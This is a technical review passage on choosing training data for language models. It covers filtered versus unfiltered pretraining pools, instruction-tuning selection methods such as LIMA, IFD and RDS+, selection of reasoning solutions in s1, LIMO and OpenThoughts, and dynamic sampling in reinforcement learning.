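The unfiltered pool gave worse results than all five filters when compute was low, but better results than all of them at the highest compute. The 15-million-parameter model never did as well on the pool as on the four looser filters, even after training for 100 billion tokens, or about 150 passes. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better on the pool than on any filter, and larger models reached that point earlier in training. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the unfiltered pool. Results on three sets of benchmark questions were noisier but followed roughly the same pattern.

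Because 2.1% of 670 million tokens is only 14 million, arguably far too few for a model of this size, Mohri and colleagues gave DCLM-Baseline 100 million tokens, more than the RefinedWeb subset contained. The unfiltered pool and the looser filters still beat it once the models were large enough and had trained for long enough.

### Adding junk on purpose

To test how much bad text a model can tolerate, Mohri and colleagues added two kinds of junk to the same pool. One was strings of made-up words, drawn at random from a list of 10,000. Models trained with these strings added did slightly worse than models trained on the pool alone, but the gap was smaller for larger models, and adding a small amount (20% of the pool) helped a little.

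The other was the extra web pages with shuffled words mentioned earlier, which helped large models but hurt small ones. At 330 million parameters, all but one of the models trained with these pages overtook the model trained on the pool alone after about 11 billion tokens. The exception, trained on eight times as much shuffled text as ordinary text, was still improving when training stopped. Mohri and colleagues point out that shuffled pages keep some information. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still contains "France" and "Paris", so a model can learn that they are related. The experiment therefore doesn't show that meaningless text helps large models, only that they can learn something useful from very poor text.

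Subramanyam and colleagues provide an estimate of what corrupted text costs when the model is small and sees each page once. They replaced half of the tokens in a share of C4 pages with random ones, and fitted the part of the loss that depends on the data as

B / (D^β × Q^γ),

where D is the number of tokens, Q is the share of intact pages, and B is a constant. For this text, β was 0.396 and γ was 0.401. Since the two are almost equal, the loss depends on D × Q, the number of tokens in intact pages. The corrupted pages were worth about nothing, but they did no further harm. By the same formula, the milder penalty mentioned earlier applies only to their translation models.

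This kind of corruption wastes compute but doesn't teach the model anything false, so filtering it out makes sense mainly when compute is scarce.

### The projected crossover

Mohri and colleagues compared the unfiltered pool with RefinedWeb at different sizes to estimate how much compute the pool would need to outperform filtered data on the real web. They recorded when the pool overtook the best result RefinedWeb could give.

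The 1-billion-parameter model needed about one pass over a pool of 670 million tokens to overtake RefinedWeb, three passes over 2 billion, and ten over 10 billion. From the smallest pool to the largest, the pool size grew 15 times, but the training needed grew about 150 times, to 100 billion tokens. Larger models needed fewer passes. The 80-million-parameter model overtook RefinedWeb on the smallest pool but not on the largest.

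Extrapolating to all 240 trillion tokens required one more assumption, either 600 training tokens per parameter or four passes over the pool. Both gave a crossover near 10³⁰ FLOPs.

At 6 FLOPs per parameter per token and 600 tokens per parameter, training a model with N parameters takes 6 × N × 600N = 3,600N² FLOPs. Setting this equal to 10³⁰ gives N ≈ 1.7 × 10¹³, or about 17 trillion parameters. The model would train on about 10¹⁶ tokens, which is 42 passes over the pool.

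Four passes would mean 960 trillion tokens. A budget of 10³⁰ FLOPs would then be enough to train a model of about 174 trillion parameters, with fewer than six tokens per parameter. The two estimates agree on the amount of computing but describe models that differ tenfold in size, so their agreement is little help in deciding what a developer should build.

Using 2025 figures, Mohri and colleagues put the largest pretraining runs at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, and they cite a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030. The crossover would take 2,000 times as much compute as those runs and ten times as much as the forecast. The crossover estimate is very uncertain because it extends a trend from pools of at most 10 billion tokens to one 24,000 times as large.

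Duplicates add to the uncertainty, because small random samples contain few of them, while the full pool contains so many that 42 passes would show the model some pages thousands of times. Mohri and colleagues don't expect duplicates to change their general conclusion, but their experiments could not test this. A safer version of their proposal would deduplicate the pool but not otherwise filter it.

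### Quality against quantity

*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* found that ten passes over filtered text beat one pass over a larger set, while Mohri and colleagues found that unfiltered text wins. These results are compatible because the experiments held different things fixed. The first fixed the number of training tokens, so every poor page replaced a better one. Mohri and colleagues fixed the pool of text and trained until more training stopped helping, so they could include poor pages without giving up better ones.

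Quality therefore matters more than quantity when a developer will run out of compute before running out of good text, as in nearly all academic projects and most small commercial models. This advantage shrinks as the training budget grows, and the evidence for that is fairly strong because it comes from different teams, data pools and filters. The evidence that the advantage eventually disappears for the whole web is much weaker. Filtering should remain useful for models that have to be small, however large the training budget.

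Mohri and colleagues also tested only filters that keep or drop a page, and gave every page they kept the same weight. Olmo 3's curve and the *InfoLaw* mixtures instead repeat the best text many times and use weaker text once. A mixture that gave even the worst pages a small weight could use the whole pool. Nobody has yet compared such a mixture with the unfiltered pool at the budgets where the pool outperforms filtered data.

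Mohri and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on everything may learn some falsehoods that their small check of web pages missed. Their pool of text also ends before 2023, so it contains little machine-written text, and they don't know whether the growing amount of it online will do harm.

Mohri and colleagues also tested only dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many of the largest current models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Mohri and colleagues suggest that these may be less stable and need more careful data selection. They also stopped after pretraining, so it is unknown whether a model trained on unfiltered text keeps its advantage after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

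## Choosing examples for instruction tuning

Pretraining takes trillions of tokens, but instruction tuning can work with a few thousand examples. The pretrained model already has most of the knowledge it needs, and this stage mainly teaches it to treat a text as a request and to answer in a suitable form. A developer can therefore be selective, but each example has more influence on the result.

### LIMA's thousand examples

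Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, made the best-known case for small sets. They fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 requests and answers, about 750,000 tokens in all:

- 400 answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums
- 200 how-to articles from wikiHow
- 150 pieces from a Reddit forum for creative writing
- 50 examples from an existing collection of language tasks
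- 200 examples that the researchers wrote themselves.

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" aimed for varied requests but answers in a uniform style. From Stack Exchange, for example, it took highly rated questions with their top answers, and dropped answers that were very short or long, used the first person or referred to other answers.

Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 new requests. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases. They also preferred LIMA to a model of the same size trained on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model.

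Zhou and colleagues then varied the training data for a 7-billion-parameter model and had ChatGPT rate its answers from 1 to 6. Removing the quality and style filters from the Stack Exchange data lowered the average rating by about 0.5, and using only wikiHow articles, which all answer "how to" questions, also lowered it. Increasing the number of examples up to 16-fold made no difference. In a separate test, adding 30 conversations to the original 1,000 examples raised the share of excellent replies in longer chats from 45% to 76%.

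"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" explained its results with the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use when interacting with users.

### The dispute over LIMA

The evidence for LIMA comes from people and models judging its answers. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) measured correctness instead. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on either LIMA's examples or 1,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. On the GSM8K test, the LIMA version solved 14.7% of the problems and the mathematics version solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared the two models' answers, it preferred the LIMA version's in 84.4% of cases and the mathematics version's in 0.24%. GPT-4o evidently favored a helpful tone even when the answer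 was wrong. The plateau Zhou and colleagues found may partly reflect the same weakness, since helpfulness ratings can level off while accuracy is still improving.

Raghavendra and colleagues trained models on increasing numbers of examples for mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Scores rose as a power of the number of examples. For mathematics and multi-step reasoning, 100 examples removed most formatting errors, but adding more examples continued to reduce reasoning errors.

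These results show that 1,000 general examples are not enough for every task. They don't show that the model learned to reason during fine-tuning, because training may instead have made an existing ability easier to use. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* tries to settle the question by measuring how much information it takes to adapt a model. It defines a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score. The program can use the model's weights without adding to its length, but any training data, extra parameters or prompt count towards it.

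Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the researchers looked for short ones that worked. For some tasks, a 151-kilobyte program was enough for strong results. But getting the best results from a model that had only been pretrained often took megabytes or gigabytes, and the later training stages reduced the size needed by several orders of magnitude. Both sides are therefore partly right, because pretraining makes strong performance possible, but a small set of examples may not be enough to reach it.

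### Scores for instruction examples

*LIMA* used simple rules to choose the 600 texts from Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and most of the rest were picked or written by hand. Later researchers had language models score every example instead. *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) asked ChatGPT to rate the accuracy of every Alpaca answer from 0 to 5, and kept the 9,229 of 52,002 examples that scored at least 4.5. GPT-4 preferred the answers of models trained on this subset to those of models trained on the full set. Three people also compared answers to 160 requests, and favoured the subset model on 63 and the full-data model on 33, with 64 ties.

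The benchmark results were less clear. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 38.8 on MMLU when trained on the subset, 36.9 on a random subset of the same size and 40.9 on all the data. The subset did slightly better than the full set on three other benchmarks, but its lead on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, was less than one problem.

A model that rates examples one at a time may miss small differences between them. *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* (2023) therefore has ChatGPT compare several versions of the same example, rewritten to be more complex or to have better answers. A scoring model learns from these comparisons and rates the whole pool for complexity and quality. In tests, selecting 6,000 examples by the quality score worked better than selecting them at random or by the other quality measures. The score's developers concluded that quality matters most when the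 pool contains many poor examples.

Instruction-following difficulty (IFD) needs no stronger model. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, define it as

IFD = loss on the answer given the instruction / loss on the answer alone.

If the instruction lowers the loss on the answer from 2.0 to 1.2, the IFD is 0.6. A score above 1 means that the instruction makes the answer harder to predict, which suggests that the two don't match, so the method drops the example. It keeps the examples with the highest scores below 1, on the theory that the model has most to learn from them. Before scoring, the model trains for one epoch on 1,000 varied examples so that it can follow instructions to some extent.

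A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the top 5% of Alpaca beat the official Alpaca model when GPT-4 judged the answers. Its average on four benchmarks was also higher, 52.1 against 50.2. However, all of that gain came from the ARC science questions, and its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge, was lower, 36.5 against 41.7. AlpaGasus also did better than the model trained on the full data when judges compared their answers, but worse on the test of knowledge.

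A high IFD is also hard to interpret. Many answers fit "Suggest a name for a cat", so the instruction does little to help the model predict the given answer, and the IFD is high even if that answer is good. *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training* (2025) treats a high IFD as a sign that the instruction is ambiguous or unhelpful, the opposite of how Li and colleagues use it.

*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) computes the score by dividing perplexities instead of losses, which can reverse the order of two examples. Suppose the instruction lowers the loss from 1.0 to 0.5 for one answer and from 3.2 to 2.4 for another. The ratio of losses is 0.50 for the first answer and 0.75 for the second, so the second looks harder. The ratios of perplexities are 0.61 and 0.45, so the first looks harder.

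*A Survey on Data Selection for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing work shows data quality matters more than quantity in instruction tuning. But *Take the essence and discard the dross* (Liu, Ke and colleagues, 2025) reviewed a dozen key studies and found that differences between their experiments made them hard to compare systematically.

### Selecting from millions of examples

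Most of these methods were designed to pick 10,000 examples or fewer from a pool of up to 200,000, but developers of widely used models often have millions to choose from. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the methods still work at that scale. Their main pool held 5.8 million examples, gathered from the data sources used for Tülu 2, an open instruction-tuned model.

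Each of the seven tests had a target set, which was a small set of examples of the task. Methods that use a target set selected 10,000 training examples for each test, while those that don't, such as IFD, made one selection for all the tests. Llama 2 7B was then fine-tuned on each selection. The table shows each method's average score when choosing from a sample of 200,000 examples and from the whole pool.

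| Method | From 200,000 | From 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Random, uniform | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| Random, equal numbers from each source | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 |
| Middle perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| Embeddings from NV-Embed-v2 | 42.7 | 41.6 |
| Embeddings from GTR | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| LESS (gradients) | 44.2 | too expensive to run |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |

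Perplexity and IFD did worse than random selection at both pool sizes, and worse still with the larger pool. A likely reason is that 10,000 examples are the top 5% of a pool of 200,000 but the top 0.17% of a pool of 5.8 million. If the score is only loosely related to usefulness, the examples with the most extreme scores are often odd ones.

IFD's results varied greatly between tests. With the larger pool, it scored 44.6 on AlpacaEval, in which a model judges open-ended answers, compared with 15.1 for a uniform random sample. On SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase from a given passage, it scored 46.6, compared with 83.6 for the random sample. The low SQuAD score fits the formula. A passage makes such an answer much easier to predict, so examples of this kind get a low IFD and the method leaves them out.

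RDS+ was the main exception to the poor results. It runs each example through the model to be fine-tuned and averages the last layer's hidden states over all the tokens. Later tokens get more weight because the model processes text from left to right, so their hidden states can reflect more of the example. In a text of three tokens, the weights are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. RDS+ then selects the pool examples most similar to those in the target set. It beat uniform random selection from the large pool by 9.8 points, or by 5 points when AlpacaEval is excluded.

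Ivison and colleagues also selected one set of 326,000 examples for all seven tests together. RDS+ averaged 50.9, within 0.1 points of the score from training on all 5.8 million examples. Random selection balanced by source averaged 47.5, and the human-designed Tülu 2 mixture averaged 49.5. When RDS+ selected more than a million examples, it did better than training on the full pool.

Scoring takes a lot of compute. Each example needs one forward pass, which takes a sixth as much compute as training on it for two epochs, so scoring 5.8 million examples takes as much as fine-tuning on about 970,000 of the same average length. If only 10,000 are selected, scoring takes nearly 100 times as much compute as training. Ivison and colleagues found that RDS+ outperformed random selection at the same total compute only when it selected roughly 326,000 examples or more. Smaller scoring models also worked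 well, and using one would lower that threshold.

RDS+ had a smaller advantage on a newer pool. With 939,000 examples from the sources of Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B as the starting model, it averaged 76.1 and balanced random selection averaged 74.7. The choice of target set also mattered more on this pool. When Ivison and colleagues replaced the examples of the seven tests with Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the average hardly changed on the first pool (50.4) but fell to 67.3 on the newer one, far below random selection. A general set of good requests is therefore not a safe substitute for examples of the target tasks.

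### Separating the representation from the selection rule

RDS+ and LESS represent examples differently, and each also needs a rule for turning similarities into a selection. Researchers had often changed the representation and the rule at the same time. Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) tested them separately in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*. They compared the representations used by RDS+, GTR embeddings and the compressed gradients of LESS. Their pool had about 198,000 examples from Tülu 2, and they selected 500 to 10,000 for each of five tasks: varied reasoning problems (BBH), coding, GSM8K, questions in several languages (TyDiQA) and difficult academic questions (MMLU-Pro). The target sets contained only 8 to 81 examples.

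To test whether similarity predicts usefulness, they sorted the pool by distance from the target set, divided it into ten bands and trained Llama 2 7B on 500 examples from each. With LESS, the loss on the target set rose steadily from the nearest band to the farthest. With the other two representations, distance was a poor predictor of the loss, and in some cases the farthest band gave the lowest loss.

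However, a lower loss did not always mean a better test score. Among models trained on the nearest bands, those whose data was chosen with GTR embeddings scored higher on four of the five tasks than those whose data was chosen with LESS, even though their loss on the target set was much higher. A developer who compares selections only by loss could easily choose one that leads to lower test scores.

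### Round-robin selection

The simplest selection rule scores each candidate by its highest similarity to any target example and takes the candidates with the top scores. The original version of LESS uses a rule of this kind. Greedy round-robin instead goes through the target examples in turn, adding the most similar candidate not yet selected for each one, and repeats until the subset is full.

Suppose the target set has one arithmetic problem and one translation, and the budget is two examples:

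| Candidate | Similarity to the arithmetic problem | Similarity to the translation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.93 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.65 |

Taking the top scores selects A and B, so the model gets no practice in translation. Round-robin selects A for the arithmetic problem and C for the translation. With a budget of four, it would add B and then D. The drawback of round-robin is that it gives every target example an equal share of the budget, even a faulty or unusual one.

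When Nayak and colleagues compared selection rules using LESS gradients, taking the top-scoring examples did worse than the other rules on three of the five tasks. Round-robin tended to be best at small budgets, while rules based on optimal transport did better at larger ones. These rules spread a fixed amount of weight from the target examples over the pool, and some can ignore outliers or give less weight to near-duplicates.

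### How far the rankings carry over

With round-robin selection, LESS gave the best results on BBH, TyDiQA and MMLU-Pro, and RDS+ was best on GSM8K. In Ivison and colleagues' results, RDS+ beat LESS by 2.2 points on average, but the studies differ largely because of which tests they included. Nearly four fifths of RDS+'s lead came from the coding test, and LESS was well ahead on TyDiQA in both studies.

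The gains over random selection generally shrank as the budget grew. With the eight target examples used for GSM8K, round-robin picks about 62 neighbours for each at a budget of 500 and 1,250 at a budget of 10,000. The later picks are less similar to the target, while a larger random sample is more likely to include useful examples.

Nayak and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the gain from choosing the closest possible subset. Part of this limit shrinks as the budget B grows, in proportion to B^(−1/d), where d is the number of dimensions in the representation. For LESS, d is 8,192, so raising the budget from 500 to 10,000 lowers that part by only 0.04%, far too little to explain the shrinking gains. That part would fall faster if the gradients vary in far fewer directions, as the researchers suggest they might.

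The ranking of selection methods also changed with the pool. With 200,000 examples from Dolci Instruct, the newer data set used for Olmo 3, RDS+ and GTR embeddings often matched or beat LESS on BBH, coding and GSM8K. LESS still led on TyDiQA, and its distances still predicted the loss on the target set. No method was consistently best. Random selection was competitive at larger budgets with both pools, much as Pandia and colleagues found when they tested difficulty scores.

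In some cases, no selection helped. Qwen3 4B scored higher on MMLU-Pro before instruction tuning than after it. The pool may have contained nothing useful that the model hadn't already learned, or the model's pretraining data may have included the test questions.

LESS can also use much less compute if a small model computes the gradients. Nayak and colleagues tried this with two 135-million-parameter models, about a fiftieth of the size of Llama 2 7B, and the selections matched or beat random ones on all five tasks. A third small model, Pythia 160M, did no better than random selection on several of the tasks, so developers should test a small model before relying on it.

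### Effects on later training

All these comparisons stop after one round of fine-tuning, but developers often train a model on general instructions first and then on mathematics, code or safety. The selection that gives the best results after the first round can leave the model harder to train in later ones.

Suppose the gradient for the current task is (1, 0) and the gradient for the next task is (0, 1). One subset has an average gradient of (1, 0.5) and another has (1, −0.5). A small training step on either subset lowers the current task's loss by the same amount, so testing on that task can't show the difference between them. But a step on the first subset also lowers the next task's loss, while a step on the second raises it.

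Yang, Zeng and Yang (2026), in *The Long-Term Effects of Data Selection in LLM Fine-Tuning*, looked for this effect over five stages: general instructions, mathematics, code, reasoning and safety. At each stage, the methods selected a quarter of the data. They measured learning speed as the average score early in the next stage, and forgetting as the average drop from the best earlier score on previous stages.

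| Selection | Current stage | Learning speed | Forgetting | Unfamiliar tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 58.2 | 0.61 | 4.8 | 54.0 |
| Highest loss | 61.9 | 0.54 | 8.6 | 48.1 |
| Gradients | 62.4 | 0.52 | 9.4 | 46.5 |
| Quality ratings | 61.1 | 0.57 | 7.5 | 50.2 |
| Variety | 59.5 | 0.63 | 4.3 | 55.7 |
| Usefulness and variety | 62.0 | 0.62 | 5.5 | 55.0 |

Selecting examples by gradients gave the best score on the current training stage but the worst results on every later stage. The selected examples covered a narrow range of skills. Random and varied selections scored lower at first but better preserved the model's other abilities. Gradient selection performed worst when the next stage had little in common with the current one.

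These numbers are better treated as an illustration than as firm evidence. Yang and colleagues describe the model only as "8B-class", list "candidate" datasets without stating which ones they used, and refer to an "intended implementation". Their gradient method also favours examples with large gradients or similarity to the current training objective, so the result may not apply to LESS with a broad target set. The risk is real, because scoring examples for the current task does nothing to protect other abilities, but its size in ordinary fine-tuning is uncertain.

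Yang and colleagues propose a method that also favors examples that cover past skills and resemble a small set of likely future tasks. Models trained on its selections learned the next stage fastest (0.67) and forgot least (3.9), but scored one point lower on the current stage than with gradient selection. Part of this advantage is unsurprising, because the method used information about future tasks that the others lacked. A developer could get some of the same protection by making sure the target set includes examples of every ability worth preserving.

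### A procedure for choosing examples

These results suggest trying the simplest options first:

1. Test the model before any instruction tuning, with a good prompt and a few worked examples. If it already does well, as Qwen3 4B did on MMLU-Pro, more training may do harm.
2. Train on random subsets of several sizes, such as 500, 2,500 and 10,000 examples, with at least three draws of each size. Try both uniform samples and samples balanced by source. The results show how much the model gains from more data and how much scores vary by chance.
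3. If small random subsets fall well short of larger ones and the budget is small, try a targeted method with round-robin selection. RDS+ is a sensible first choice because it needs only a forward pass. LESS with a small, tested proxy model is worth comparing with it.
4. Judge each subset by the accuracy of the trained model on separate test questions, including some for abilities outside the target set. If more training will follow, repeat the comparison after the next stage.

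RDS+ is the best-supported method for selecting hundreds of thousands of examples from a pool of millions, though random selection is a strong alternative when the developer has already curated the pool.

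## Choosing problems and solutions for training reasoning

A reasoning model writes a long solution, often checking and correcting itself, before it gives an answer. Developers can teach this by fine-tuning the model on solutions from a stronger model, called the teacher, or by using reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

### How s1 and LIMO chose a thousand solutions

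In early 2025, two teams each reported strong results from fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on about a thousand worked solutions. Their main test was AIME 2024, an American school competition with 30 difficult questions, so each question is worth 3.3 percentage points.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources and had Google's Gemini write a solution to each. They then narrowed the set in three steps:

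1. Remove failed requests and badly formatted questions, leaving 51,581.
2. Remove every question that the 7-billion or 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 could already solve, leaving 24,496.
3. Pick a subject at random, then a question from it, favouring those with long solutions. Repeat until the set has 1,000 questions.

"s1: Simple test-time scaling" took 384 of its 1,000 training examples directly from trusted sources. It did not filter solutions for correctness, because the goal was to teach the model the process of reasoning. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the solutions in the final set correct.

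In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) started with tens of millions of problems and dropped those that a small mathematics model could solve in a few attempts. From the rest, they selected 817 problems, balanced across topics, that even strong reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 often failed to solve. They gathered solutions from people and several models, discarded those with wrong answers, and chose solutions with a clear structure, full explanations of the key steps and frequent checking. Training on this set raised the AIME score from 16.5% to 57.1%.

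Ye and colleagues also tested their criteria separately, using 500 problems at a time. Training on the solutions they rated best gave an AIME score about 15 points higher than training on those they rated worst. Training on past AIME problems gave 51.5%, about 16 points more than training on easy problems. Past AIME problems also resemble the test most closely, so difficulty may not explain the whole gain.

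### What the 56.7% includes

The best-known score for s1, 56.7%, depends on extra computing at test time. When the model generates the marker that ends its reasoning, a program replaces the marker with "Wait", which makes the model continue and sometimes correct a mistake. Without these extensions, the score is 50.0%, or 15 correct answers instead of 17.

Muennighoff and colleagues left out the extensions when they compared training sets. MATH500 contains competition problems, and GPQA Diamond contains PhD-level science questions.

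| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chosen by all the criteria | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| 1,000 at random | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| 1,000 spread evenly over subjects | 26.7 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
| All 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

Under the same conditions, training on the full pool of 59,000 examples led to one more correct AIME answer than training on the 1,000 selected examples. The 95% interval for this difference runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better for the full pool. The experiment therefore shows that 1,000 chosen examples can come close to the performance of all 59,000, with 7 GPU-hours of training instead of 394, but not that they are better.

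The selected set beat a random thousand examples by four questions on AIME, but by a much smaller margin on MATH500. Choosing only the longest solutions gave the best GPQA score, 59.6, but seemed to do worse than the selected set on AIME, where the 95% interval for the difference runs from 37 points lower to no difference.

### Larger sets on a common test

Dohmatob and colleagues list AIME scores of 50.2% for 114,000 examples, 53.3% for 59,000 and 56.7% for 1,000. These scores don't show that more data does harm, because they come from different evaluations and only the last includes extra computing at test time.

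In *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested the released models under the same conditions, averaging eight attempts at each question. They also trained their own models on correct DeepSeek-R1 solutions from across the branches of mathematics. They describe these training sets as random, but chose long solutions for the runs below. All the models started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

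| Training set | All 30 questions | 12 hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6 | 1.0 |
| s1 (1,000) | 35.8 | 8.3 |
| LIMO (817) | 53.8 | 28.1 |
| s1.1 (1,000) | 56.3 | 31.3 |
| Sun and colleagues' 1,000 | 55.7 | 28.4 |
| Sun and colleagues' 10,000 | 66.7 | 52.1 |
| OpenThoughts (114,000) | 64.2 | 47.9 |
| OpenThoughts2 (1 million) | 71.7 | 64.6 |

The larger sets did better on the whole test as well as on the hard questions, but the returns diminished quickly. The first thousand examples added 41 points to the overall score, and the next nine thousand added 11. In Sun and colleagues' own runs, going from 10,000 to 20,000 examples brought no further gain.

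The figures for hard questions exaggerate the weakness of small sets. Sun and colleagues called a question "medium" if models trained on small sets solved it more than half the time, so the hard group consists of questions those models did poorly on. The 64.6%, which Dohmatob and colleagues give as 64.9%, also comes from only 62 successes in 96 attempts. On the four hardest questions, every model fine-tuned on solutions scored close to zero.

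Careful selection added little in these tests. Training on Sun and colleagues' thousand questions worked about as well as training on LIMO or s1.1. Choosing a thousand questions for their similarity to the hard test questions raised the score on the hard questions from 28.4% to 33.6%, but doubling the size of the ordinary set raised it more.

### Why the results differ

Dohmatob and colleagues use their theory of pruning to explain the contrast. In that theory, hard examples are best when data is plentiful and the labels come from a good source. They argue that the base model is already strong on most AIME questions, so a few hard examples are enough to refine its abilities, but that it is weak on the hardest questions and needs more data for them. This explanation fits the common test poorly, because the base model solved only 14.6% of the questions on that test, and more data helped on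 all but the hardest.

The choice of teacher explains much of the difference. *s1.1* keeps the s1 questions but replaces Gemini's solutions with DeepSeek-R1's (*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, 2026). In Sun and colleagues' test, this change raised the score by 20.5 points, more than the gain from s1's selection over a random subset.

Training settings matter too. Ye and colleagues trained the model that scored 50.2% with 114,000 examples. The OpenThoughts team's own model, trained on the same data, scored 64.2% in the common test. LIMO's score fell from 57.1% to 53.8% in that test, so the higher score was not simply due to an easier test. Ye and colleagues' settings probably suited their small set better than the large one.

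Larger sets could also do better partly because models train on them for more steps. Sun and colleagues made five passes over each set, so the model with 10,000 examples trained for ten times as many steps as the model with 1,000. In the Olmo 3 experiment described earlier, which held the amount of training equal, many passes over a few hundred worked solutions beat one pass over a far larger set. Someone who trains on a small set for only a few passes may therefore underrate it.

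The base model's prior knowledge matters most. Ye and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 scored 57.1% after training on LIMO, while the older Qwen1.5 model of the same size scored 10.0%. They attribute the difference to Qwen2.5's better mathematical pretraining. Another possible explanation is that Qwen2.5's training data included benchmark questions, a risk that *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) emphasises. But Sun and colleagues found the same patterns on AIME 2025, which was held after Qwen2.5's release, so prior exposure cannot fully explain the results.

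Small sets also failed with a smaller model. Li, Zou and Liu (2025), in *LIMR*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the s1 and LIMO sets. The model scored 15.8% on AIME 2024 after training on either set, slightly lower than before. It can handle only 4,096 tokens, fewer than many long solutions need, so it may be unusually ill-suited to this kind of training.

### Filtering questions and answers in OpenThoughts

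In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) tested each step of selection in more than 1,000 experiments. For each option, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 examples and averaged the results over eight tests of mathematics, code and science.

The source of the questions made a large difference. The best code source gave an average score 17.2 points higher than the worst. Mixing in more sources lowered the score, from 41.3 with the two best code sources to 36.4 with the top 16. Choosing questions only for variety also did badly in the s1 comparison.

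Filtering the questions also helped. For code, the best method was to have a language model rate the difficulty of each question and keep the hardest. For mathematics and science, the best method was to have a model answer each question and keep the questions with the longest answers. Compared with choosing questions at random, the best filter improved results by 4% in mathematics and 6% in code. These filters did better than embeddings or fastText classifiers, which developers use for pretraining data.

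Filtering the answers did not help. For mathematics, Guha and colleagues generated 63,200 answers and compared several ways of choosing half of them. Training on a random half gave a score of 41.6, while training on answers verified by a GPT model gave 40.0. This is consistent with s1, which also did well despite its many wrong solutions. One possible reason is that a long solution with a wrong ending still contains many useful steps. Another is that a correctness filter removes more answers to hard questions than to easy ones.

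QwQ-32B was the best teacher, although DeepSeek-R1 itself scores higher on average. On mathematics questions, training on solutions from QwQ-32B gave a score of 44.2, compared with 41.6 for solutions from DeepSeek-R1. Training on a sample of each teacher's solutions is therefore a better way to compare teachers than looking at their benchmark scores.

Guha and colleagues then combined the best options, with 16 answers to each question, in a set of 1.2 million examples. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model scored 69.0% on AIME 2024 and 53.3% on AIME 2025. In their smaller runs, scores rose with the number of examples and, at a given size, with better selection. A thousand good solutions can produce most of the gain in a strong base model, but the evidence does not support stopping there if a good teacher can supply more.

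### When a problem teaches nothing

In reinforcement learning, the training program has the model make several attempts at each problem and gives each attempt a reward, usually 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO, a widely used method, then computes

advantage = (reward − average reward for the problem) / standard deviation of those rewards.

The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt gets an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

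For a problem with pass rate p and n independent attempts,

chance of a mixed result = 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Pass rate | 8 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 20% or 80% | 83% | over 99.9% |
| 5% or 95% | 34% | 96% |
| 1% or 99% | 8% | 47% |

The most useful problems change during training. A problem the model could never solve at the start may become useful later, while one it initially solved half the time may become too easy. A subset chosen once, before training, therefore goes out of date.

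### Dynamic sampling

*DAPO* (2025), which describes an open reinforcement-learning system, introduced a remedy called dynamic sampling. The program draws extra problems, discards those whose attempts all pass or all fail, and continues until the batch is full. In DAPO's experiment, the model reached the same performance in less time with dynamic sampling.

Generating the discarded attempts still takes computing power. If every problem had a pass rate of 95%, the program would need about three times as many attempts to fill a batch. *Confucius3-Math* (2025), which describes a model for teaching school mathematics, reports sometimes needing three to nine times as many. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), accuracy after about step 75 was also lower with dynamic sampling than without it.

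Dynamic sampling also discards the hardest problems most of the time, though these may be the ones the model most needs to practise. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) instead gives harder problems more attempts. With 64 attempts instead of 8, a problem with a 5% pass rate gives a mixed result 96% of the time.

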